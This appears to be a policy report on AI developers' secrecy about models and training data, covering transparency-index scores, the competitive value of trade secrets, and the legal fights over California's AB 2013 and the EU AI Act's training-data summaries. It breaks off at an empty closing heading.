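One of Wan and colleagues' examples is less convincing. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but in 2025 it gave a total of 7.38 million chip-hours on a newer type of chip and not the number of chips. They count this as a partial loss, but total chip-hours are more useful for estimating compute than the number of chips without their running time.

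On the index, Meta and OpenAI went from the two most open of the six companies in 2023 to the two least open in 2025. The new indicators alone cannot explain this, because the other four companies were scored on the same indicators and still did better than in 2023. The index therefore does not show that the whole industry became steadily more secretive over that period.

The index also started too late to record the biggest change. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report seven months before the first edition, so the 2023 average of 37 was measured after a leading developer had stopped publishing basic technical details. Developers' own documents are better evidence for the period since 2020, and OpenAI's show a clear decline in technical detail.

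The 2025 edition was still the latest in early October 2026. Wan and colleagues expected the next one to show more openness about training data, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of it. Other evidence from 2026 suggests little improvement so far. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published their summaries. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that most developers release models without the code used to build them.

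### How much of the silence is trade secrecy?

Some companies gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic described information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators and said it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". It missed 54 points in total, so by its own account, commercial confidentiality explains about half of the points it missed. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information for 33 indicators, but Wan and colleagues report no similar general justification from Amazon.

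Google gave more specific reasons for withholding information. It cited trade secrets and reverse engineering for compute and architecture, and confidential business information for the total cost of development. For training data, it cited the risk of "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer will collect it. For environmental impact, it said the industry had no standard reporting method.

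Google argues that a rival could combine its compute figure with the number of parameters and other details to work out how Google builds its models. This is plausible, since anyone who knows the compute and the number of parameters can estimate the amount of training data using a rule of thumb that fits GPT-3. But Google does not publish the number of parameters either. Without it, a rival could not tell whether Google had trained a small model on a lot of data or a large model on less, so the compute figure would reveal the scale of Google's investment but little about its methods. The argument is therefore a good reason not to publish all of these numbers together, but a weaker reason to publish none of them.

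Security explains less of what companies withhold than they suggest. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, even though the subject is sensitive. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

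Legal risk is probably an important reason developers withhold information about training data. Copyright holders are suing several developers, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case. Blankvoort and colleagues attribute the growing secrecy about data to both competition and the wish to avoid liability. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that a company that reports a danger in its own model may make it easier for injured customers to sue.

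Developers that release their weights are still secretive about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full recipe for its training data. Although these developers have already given their models to competitors, their secrecy about data does not show which of these motives is at work, because data may be both their one remaining advantage and their greatest legal liability.

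Contracts explain little of the low scores, because the researchers generally award the point when a company clearly says that a contract prevents it from disclosing something.

Companies leave some information undisclosed because publishing it is a low priority. In 2024, companies revealed new information on more than 16 indicators each because they were asked for it, so they are unlikely to have been guarding all of it as a trade secret. One company declined to take part in 2025 because its team was too busy, and another because it did not consider itself an AI developer. British lawmakers criticised Google for publishing its Gemini 2.5 documentation late, but since Google did publish it, the company was not keeping all of its contents secret permanently.

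Wan and colleagues attribute differences in disclosure mainly to each company's own choices. In every major upstream area, at least one company scored zero and another scored at least 90%, so market conditions do not prevent a company from being open. But the scores do not show that disclosure is equally risky for every company. IBM can publish the recipe for a $10 million model at little risk if its rivals already have better ones. A company with the world's most capable model has more to lose, and the index cannot measure how much.

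The scores roughly limit how much of the nondisclosure trade secrecy can explain. The average company missed about 59 points in 2025. About 25 of those were upstream, where most of the valuable technical secrets are, and the other 34 concerned the model and its use. A few of the 34 could also involve trade secrets, such as architecture details or the names of the largest customers. But some upstream items, such as the amount of water used in training, are unlikely to qualify. A rival would also gain little from learning whether a company that is asked to delete someone's data also removes it from its training material. The privacy policies of Amazon, Google and Meta did not explain this.

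## Would disclosure cost developers their competitive advantage?

A developer that publishes how it made a model helps its rivals. How much it helps them depends on what it publishes and how soon they would have found out anyway.

### The case for secrecy

A company that does research pays for its failed attempts as well as its successes. If rivals can immediately copy the result, they benefit without paying for the research, and the company has less reason to do it. Patents and trade secrets exist partly to solve this problem. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, whom Kilic quotes, defends trade secrets as part of the "social policy designed to encourage innovation".

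AI developers spend far more of their computing budget on experiments and other development work than on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models they never released. The OpenAI figure is uncertain because Epoch AI worked it out from reports of the company's expenses, whereas the Chinese companies disclosed their total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

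A rival could save money by learning which of a developer's experiments had worked, which had failed, or just that something is possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that the industry has "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He did not explain the figure, and he had a reason to stress the secrets' value because he was asking for government help against industrial espionage. Still, a few lines of code could plausibly sum up a very expensive series of experiments.

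xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a similar argument about data. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. Its complaint called datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes the reasoning. Developers compete to find good sources that others have missed. If OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset, it would almost certainly acquire the same one, and xAI would do the same to OpenAI. xAI also argues that consumers would gain much less than rivals. A driver can't tell whether a navigation model trained on 10,000 road maps is better than one trained on 1,000, except by using it.

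Rivals can also combine disclosures that reveal little on their own, as Google argued about its compute figures. For example, they could read a data summary alongside research papers, job advertisements and the model's answers.

For AI developers, patents are a poor substitute for secrecy. An inventor must publish the invention in return for the right to stop others from using it for about 20 years. This works best when competitors sell the invention openly, but developers train models in private, so a patent holder would struggle to find out that a rival had copied its training method. Patents are also slow. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, and by an estimate that Bucknall and colleagues cite, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given result to a quarter in that time.

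### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the best mixture of web pages, code, books and other text for its next model. It trains 50 small test models, each on a different mixture, at $800,000 per model. It then uses the best mixture in a final training run that costs $10 million. The search costs $40 million, or 80% of the total, which is within the range that Denain and Wu found.

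A rival wants to build a similar model and would otherwise test the same 50 mixtures. If the laboratory publishes its exact mixture, the rival might run only five tests, to check that the mixture suits its own design. If the laboratory publishes only a summary of the source types and the total amount of text, the rival might rule out ten of the 50.

| What the laboratory publishes | Tests the rival still runs | Cost to the rival | Saving |
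|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | $40 million | None |
| A summary | 40 | $32 million | $8 million |
| A list of 25 mixtures that failed | 25 | $20 million | $20 million |
| The exact mixture | 5 | $4 million | $36 million |

Suppose the better mixture would earn the laboratory an extra $60 million if nobody else had it for a year, but only $25 million if the rival matched it immediately. The search would be worth its $40 million cost in the first case but not in the second, so a rule that required the laboratory to publish the exact mixture could stop it from searching. A rule that required only a summary probably would not, because the rival would still have most of the work to do.

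How much the rival saves depends on what the summary discloses. If the rival learns only that the laboratory used web pages, code and books, it saves nothing, because it knew that already. If the summary names an unusual archive, the rival may gain much more than $8 million, because it can license the archive too. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company with a new rule of thumb for filtering data, which can keep the rule secret while disclosing that it filters its data.

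Secrecy also costs the laboratory's rivals money. If five of them each repeat the search, they spend a total of $200 million to discover something the laboratory already knows. A disclosure law would apply to the rivals too, so each developer would learn from the others' disclosures, although the one with the best secrets would still lose more than it gained. xAI says in its complaint that it would copy OpenAI's data sources if it knew them, so it would gain something from a law that made OpenAI publish them.

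### How much do secrets matter?

The best evidence on this question comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares each model's score on a broad test of ability with its training compute, release date and developer. This separated the effect of compute from progress shared across the field and from advantages particular to one company.

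Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the most capable models. The compute used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in technique had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Reading about a method does not give a rival the hardware, so this evidence suggests that secrecy protects a fairly small part of the leaders' advantage.

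Company-specific advantages were real, however, and they mattered more for smaller models. Microsoft got about as much from its compute as a small developer would have got from 60 times the amount. For DeepSeek the figure was 2.3. These advantages may come from secret methods and data, but also from good engineers, whom a rival would not gain through disclosure. Even after accounting for compute and release date, some models were about 41 times as efficient as others from the same company, so a rival that knew the company's general approach might not be able to repeat its best results.

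The 80–90% figure helps explain why the best model of 2025 was so much better than the best of 2023, but it is less reassuring for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they compete with each other at the same time. If they have similar amounts of compute, a secret method that lets one of them get twice as much from it could put that developer ahead. Many of the compute figures for their models are also presumably outside estimates.

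AI developers' secrets don't seem to last long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that new frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, spread even faster. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 and closely guarded its methods. By March 2025, Amodei had credited OpenAI with the idea and said that Anthropic had made such models too. DeepSeek had also released one, although OpenAI accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026).

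*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly observes that news of improvements seems to leak quickly and that researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from very little information. Critics can argue from this that secrecy achieves little, but developers can reply that if rivals need so little information, even a short summary might be enough for them to reproduce an advance.

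Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers learn from leaders. Followers that do should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without one family of models whose costs are very uncertain. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

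Secrecy therefore seems to give developers a temporary lead rather than a permanent one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly argues that secrecy could substantially slow developers with small budgets, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as the field shared some of its advances. A lead of a few months can still be valuable to a company competing for customers.

### The critics' case

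Critics generally accept that developers have some real secrets but think they claim too many. The Copyright Alliance's *Requiring AI Transparency Won't Destroy the Trade Secrets of AI Companies* concedes that a model's weights could be a trade secret. But it argues that the identity of scraped works is not, because anyone can find the works online and many developers use the same collections, such as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and Books3 (a collection of books). The Alliance represents copyright owners, who want to know whether developers have used their work. Its argument is convincing for the name of a widely used source but weaker for the data mixture.

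Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that companies should justify their secrecy claims separately for each type of information. Public datasets and open-source data-cleaning tools are not secret, and nobody can rebuild a dataset from a summary of it. It is also unclear what a rival would gain from learning how a company anonymises personal data. But Open Future says that information about sources could help start-ups find good data to license. It considers this help to competitors a benefit and xAI considers it a harm, though both agree that the names of some sources are commercially valuable.

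*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law may protect specific information but do not stop expertise and general methods from spreading when people change jobs. Companies do try to enforce these protections. For example, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses a former engineer of taking trade secrets and breaking a confidentiality agreement. It is much harder to stop an engineer from remembering which approaches failed. However, knowledge spreads more slowly through staff moves than through publication, and a move usually helps only one rival.

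Some companies disclose a lot and still compete. The usual example is IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, but it is not competing to have the most capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic are better examples because both published summaries of their training data under the law that xAI is challenging. Developers rarely disclose how much they spend on research computing, but Z.ai and MiniMax did when they wanted to sell shares, evidently because they valued the money more than the secrecy.

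Anthropic's interpretability research is a less useful example. Amodei said that the company published all of it despite "fierce commercial competition", but also that the work had no commercial value for about the first four years. Its publication is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer would lose by publishing something valuable.

Industry groups have mostly argued from principle when addressing European regulators. CCIA Europe (2025), which represents technology companies, proposed its own template for describing training data, on the principle that transparency "may not compromise AI model safety, trade secrets, or confidential business information". DIGITALEUROPE (2024), another trade association, also wanted the training data summary to protect trade secrets, but accepted that it should be detailed enough to help copyright owners. Open Future quotes an earlier paper in which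 CCIA wanted trade secrets safeguarded "at all costs". These principles do not help a regulator decide which facts would harm a company if disclosed.

Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* proposes that companies should have to show a specific and proportionate harm from disclosure. xAI has already had trouble doing this. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a federal judge found its claim too general and abstract. Requiring companies to be specific would also help expose other motives for secrecy, such as hiding a copyright problem or poor safety testing.

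A more radical argument is that weaker incentives would be good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing to build extremely capable AI. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe its speed creates. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In Gan's main scenario, the dangerous period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

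These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Gan also notes that real releases come late and leave things out, so a published data summary would not have this effect. But in the model, as developers claim, secrecy increases the reward for research, and the disagreement is over whether society should want a larger reward.

### When a valuable fact is also relevant to risk

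Some facts that would help a rival are also needed to judge whether a model is dangerous. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, because compute is a rough guide to capability. If a developer invents a method that makes its compute ten times as effective, its next model could fall below the threshold and still be as capable as models above it. Such a gain is plausible, since Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold in about two years.

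A regulator and a rival would want to know about the new method for the same reason, but the regulator mainly needs to know how large the gain is, while the rival needs to know how to achieve it. The developer could report the size of the gain and keep the method secret. This would still tell rivals that such a gain is possible, but that is worth much less to them than the method.

Safeguards are harder to handle this way. Bucknall and colleagues point out that good safeguards can be commercially valuable because they make a model easier to release. The details an evaluator needs to find a safeguard's weaknesses would also help a rival copy it or a criminal get around it. A general description is safe to publish but of little use to the evaluator.

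Data sources raise the same problem. xAI says it already publishes what consumers need, which is how its models perform on tests. But Hattingh notes that information about the training data helps outsiders assess whether a model had already seen the test questions, and how great the risk of data poisoning is. The test results are therefore harder to trust without some of the training data information that xAI wants to withhold.

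If a less detailed version is not enough, the developer can give the details to fewer people. Gauci distinguishes publication, which carries a real competitive risk, from disclosure to a regulator who must keep the information secret. Hattingh accepts that confidential disclosure could meet part of the public's need. But he argues that people sometimes discover a risk only after the information is public, as when an ingredient turns out to be toxic. A regulator who asks only about known risks could miss a new one.

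### Which claims are strongest?

A claim of competitive harm is strongest when disclosure would let a rival skip expensive work and the rival could not easily get the information elsewhere. The table ranks the main types of information from the strongest claim to the weakest.

| Item | Strength of the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very strong | A rival with the file has the finished model |
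| Data that nobody else has | Strong | A rival could train on it directly |
| New training methods and details of architecture | Strong at first | They save a rival many experiments, especially if it has similar compute |
| Exact data mixture and filtering rules | Strong at first | They save a rival most of the search |
| Chain of thought | Fairly strong | A rival could use it as training material |
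| Names of unusual data sources | Moderate | A rival could try to license the same data, but would have to find the money and the owner might refuse |
| Details of safeguards | Moderate | A rival could copy them, though security is usually the better reason to withhold them |
| Training compute | Weak alone, moderate with the model's size | The two numbers together reveal roughly how much data the developer used |
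| Activations | Weak for a few inputs, stronger for a large collection | A large collection might help a rival to reconstruct the model |
| Risk test results for a released model | Weak | Rivals can run many of the same tests themselves |
| Names of widely used public datasets | Weak | Rivals already know and use them |
| Whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material | Very weak | The answer saves a rival no work, though it may expose the developer to lawsuits |

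Most of these claims weaken as the information ages. OpenAI had a plausible reason to hide GPT-4's size from competitors in March 2023, but by late 2026 those competitors had built much better models, and it is hard to see how the number could still help them. Developers could publish many such details after a year or two at little commercial cost, although trade secret law does not require them to.

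## Can the law make a developer describe training data it calls secret?

California and the European Union now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. California's law makes no exception for trade secrets, and xAI has asked the federal courts to block it. The European law requires developers to give regulators detailed information in confidence and the public a shorter account.

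### California's AB 2013

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if the systems were released since January 2022 and are available to Californians, free or paid. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI objects that the definition of a developer is very broad because it includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system.

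A developer must post documentation on its website, including a "high-level summary" of its datasets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists the 12 topics that the summary must address:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
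- whether it includes personal information or aggregate information about consumers;
- any cleaning or other processing;
- when the developer collected the data and when it first used it; and
- whether the system uses synthetic data, which a computer generates.

Systems used solely for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence are exempt, but the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that there is no exemption for trade secrets. California's later law on frontier AI safety does let developers redact trade secrets.

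AB 2013 does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. This is the most important question, since the level of detail determines how much the summary could help a rival. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the state's attorney general had issued no guidance and had not yet enforced the law. AB 2013 has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair competition.

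Even a good summary may not show whether a developer trained on a particular work. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. The summary might name a dataset and give the period when xAI collected it, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. She would still have to find the dataset and look for the drawing herself.

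### When is disclosure a taking?

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which also binds the states, bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the clause protects trade secrets.

To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit research on their safety. In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to publish much of this research and to use it when considering applications from Monsanto's competitors. Monsanto argued that this took its trade secrets.

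The Court agreed that disclosure destroys a trade secret, because the owner can no longer exclude anyone from it. But whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that its research would remain confidential. The answer varied with the law in force when Monsanto submitted it:

| When Monsanto submitted the research | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
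|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing specific about confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose research that the company had marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The EPA could disclose it, under published conditions | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the conditions and could choose whether to submit its research in return for permission to sell a pesticide. Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block the law, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation.

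Courts consider three factors when a regulation restricts the use of property without seizing it: the owner's expectations, the economic impact on the owner, and the character of the government's action. These factors come from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld the city's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court applied these factors to a Massachusetts disclosure law and struck it down. The law required tobacco companies to report each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could benefit public health. The lead opinion found that the companies could reasonably expect their recipes to stay secret, and that the lists would make the recipes much easier to reverse-engineer. The opinion also said,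 in a passage that xAI quotes, that a state wishing to destroy valuable trade secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

*Reilly* is a better precedent for xAI than *Monsanto*, because the tobacco companies had no explicit promise of confidentiality and still won. But *Reilly* does not bind courts in California, and in 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas rule that made a syrup manufacturer disclose its ingredients on the label, over the manufacturer's objection.

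### xAI's takings claim

xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their size and its methods of cleaning them. It gives the example of legal data. Most developers might collect court decisions from the courts' own websites, but one that also used the legal website Justia or the Government Publishing Office might gain an advantage. Both of these sources are public, so the secret would be the decision to use them.

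xAI has a good case that it takes reasonable measures to protect this information. Its employees sign confidentiality provisions and can use only the datasets they need, for as long as a project requires. The company also cites court orders that protect AI training data from disclosure during lawsuits. These orders support the view that datasets can be commercially sensitive, but they concern material far more detailed than a public summary.

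xAI's main argument is that AB 2013 takes its property automatically, without any need to weigh the *Penn Central* factors. It relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. xAI reasons that forced publication similarly takes away its right to exclude others from its secrets. A difficulty is that *Monsanto* also recognised this right as central to a trade secret and still asked what the company could reasonably expect.

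If a court does weigh the factors, xAI's expectation of secrecy is stronger for some models than for others. xAI began developing models in early 2023 and had released Grok-1 before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, so it had no warning of the law when it built that model. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed the bill. Under *Monsanto*'s reasoning, xAI would find it harder to argue that it expected secrecy for datasets it assembled after the signing. Its claim is stronger for the 2023 datasets, but information about them has probably lost much of its value, unless xAI still uses the same sources.

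xAI could answer that Monsanto received a government permit in exchange for its research, while xAI receives nothing from California. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 2015, when it held that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which growers could be made to give up part of their crop. xAI also says that AB 2013 provides no way to obtain compensation, which was the reason the Court gave for refusing to block the pesticide law.

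xAI repeats the argument from its complaint that disclosure would help competitors more than consumers when it discusses the character of the law. The argument leaves out other people who would read the disclosures, such as copyright owners and researchers.

In an order dated 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He did not have to settle most of the arguments above. The company's complaint described how AI developers behave in general. According to PPC Land, xAI did not allege that it used any unique dataset, that its datasets were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It also acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap.

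According to Chambers, the judge accepted that dataset details could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But a company claiming trade secrecy has to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from common knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of X.AI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

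A company cannot describe its secrets in a public complaint without giving them away, but courts regularly let parties file sensitive material under seal, which lets the judge read it without making it public. xAI can still produce such evidence later in the case, but until it does, nobody can tell whether it has an unusual dataset to protect.

### The speech and vagueness claims

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, including the freedom not to speak. The outcome depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. There are three possible tests:

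- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
- Under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, the state can usually require a business to disclose facts that are not controversial, as long as the burden is not undue.

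xAI wants strict scrutiny. It relies on a 2024 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which applied that test to a law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation. It also argues that AB 2013 discriminates between viewpoints, because it exempts models for security and defence but not, for example, models for creative writing. Finally, it says that the state wants to influence what models say by exposing "biased" data.

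Sokhansanj considers the argument about exemptions weak and notes that the law does not require developers to report on bias. The judge was also not persuaded by xAI's argument about bias. He found that the phrase it relied on, about data "riddled" with bias, came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from the statute or any legislator.

The judge decided that the summary was probably commercial speech, because it helps people choose between competing products, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. xAI had argued that no consumer could use information about datasets to evaluate a model, which he thought strained credulity. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary. He therefore saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, which was not enough to suspend the law.

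xAI's third claim is that AB 2013 is too vague to follow. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot tell whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. xAI also asks whether "yes" is enough when developers must state whether their data includes copyrighted material. The judge observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He found too little in the record to conclude that the law was probably unconstitutional.

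The complaint about length is fair, but it undermines the takings claim, because xAI may not have to reveal any secrets if a short summary is enough. xAI posted a brief disclosure on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, and told the court that it contained no trade secrets. If California accepts that disclosure, xAI will have complied without losing anything. California declined to rule out enforcement, which is one reason the judge let the case proceed.

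Sokhansanj similarly argues that if the attorney general treats the general summaries posted by OpenAI and Anthropic as adequate, xAI would have to explain why its own summary would need to reveal more.

The refusal left open whether AB 2013 is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). xAI could still win at trial with better evidence.

### The appeal

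xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March 2026, in case No. 26-1591. Its opening brief, filed in May, called the judge's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the attorney general's argument that facts which help consumers choose an AI system are "classic commercial speech".

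Several organisations filed briefs in support of California. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed one with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief compares the summary to an ingredient label and asks the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test instead of the one Judge Bernal used. It says that users care about the data for different reasons. For example, artists want to know whether developers paid for training material, and companies in regulated industries want to know whether a product could expose them to liability.

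The comparison with an ingredient label does not settle the trade secret question, because *Reilly* itself concerned a list of ingredients. A food label usually leaves the recipe secret, and a manufacturer can often write "natural flavours" without naming the flavours. So how well the comparison fits AB 2013 depends on how much detail California demands.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also argues for a relaxed test, even though it exists to defend free speech and xAI presents its case as a defence of free speech. The institute argues that the law informs users and does not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

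In a brief, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), another non-profit organisation, and a group of AI researchers argue that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and the answers to tests, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). CAIDP adds in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best way to stop a model from helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and that outsiders cannot check whether a developer has done so without information about the data. A high-level summary would help only a little, because a developer could report that it had filtered its data for dangerous material, but readers could not check that the filter worked.

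Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that they appeared sceptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November, so AB 2013 remained in force.

The drug price case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), may help California more against the speech claim than against the takings claim. xAI points out that AB 2013 requires publication in every case and gives companies no way to mark information as confidential, unlike laws under which officials decide case by case whether the public needs the information. California could have reduced its legal risk by including such a procedure, though companies might then have marked nearly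 everything as confidential.

Sokhansanj expects the speech claim to have the wider consequences. If the courts accepted xAI's narrow view of commercial speech, companies could use it against other AI transparency laws and against disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. A ruling on trade secrets would affect fewer laws, because many disclosure laws already let companies withhold secrets from the public.

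### Different audiences in Europe

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to provide information to three audiences.

The EU AI Act requires a developer to prepare technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation must describe where the training data came from, how the developer selected it and how much there was. It must also cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the design of the training process, and the compute and energy used. OpenAI left much of this information out of its GPT-4 report. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

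The second audience is companies that build the model into their own products. They receive enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

Every developer of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The Act's preamble says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should help copyright owners enforce their rights while taking account of trade secrets.

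Article 78 requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary for their work, must protect it against cyberattacks and must delete it when they no longer need it. A developer therefore cannot refuse to give the AI Office its documentation just because competitors would find it useful. The Commission can also examine a model directly in some circumstances.

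The AI Office sees the documentation only if it requests it, so a developer's file may go unread. If an official does read it, outsiders cannot tell whether the official found anything wrong. Confidentiality makes fuller disclosure possible, but the public then has to rely on the authority's expertise and willingness to act.

The Commission published a template for the public summary in July 2025. It is more specific than AB 2013 on some subjects and less demanding on others:

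| Subject | California's AB 2013 | The EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Number of data points, which can be a range | One of three broad bands for text, with separate bands for other types of data |
| Websites | Sources, with no stated level of detail | The top 10% of internet domains by amount of content collected, with a shorter list for small companies |
| Licensed data | Sources or owners of datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them | Whether the developer has licences from copyright owners, and for what types of content |
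| Synthetic data | Whether the system uses it | Whether the developer used it, and which general-purpose models produced it |
| Trade secrets | No exemption | Less detail for the types of data that the Commission considers more sensitive |

The template protects most of what a rival would find useful. Its middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which would cover both GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and a dataset 30 times as large. Developers do not have to give the exact data mixture or name the publishers that have licensed material to them.

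The list of domains is the most revealing part. A large news publisher could use it to learn that a developer had collected its articles, and a rival developer could look for sites that it had missed. The list includes only the domains that supplied the most content, so a small personal website is unlikely to appear.

xAI's complaint that it cannot tell how much to write would be harder to make about the template, which sets out the fields a developer has to fill in. The Commission also decided in advance how much detail each type of data requires, so a developer does not have to prove in court that a particular source is secret. The disadvantage is that the same limits protect developers with no real secrets, such as one whose licensing deals have already been in the news.

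### What developers have published

The largest developers have so far disclosed little under either law. Timing may partly explain why Blankvoort and colleagues found no European summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. A developer has until August 2027 to publish a summary for a model that was on the European market before August 2025. For newer models, the duty applied immediately, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to impose fines until August 2026. These fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

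Sokhansanj describes the summary OpenAI posted under California's law as particularly general. California lets a developer choose how much detail to give, at least until the attorney general objects, while the European template calls for a list of domains. The California summary therefore shows that publishing a general description does OpenAI little harm, but not that it could publish a European summary as easily.

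## What is redacted from safety documents, and who checks?

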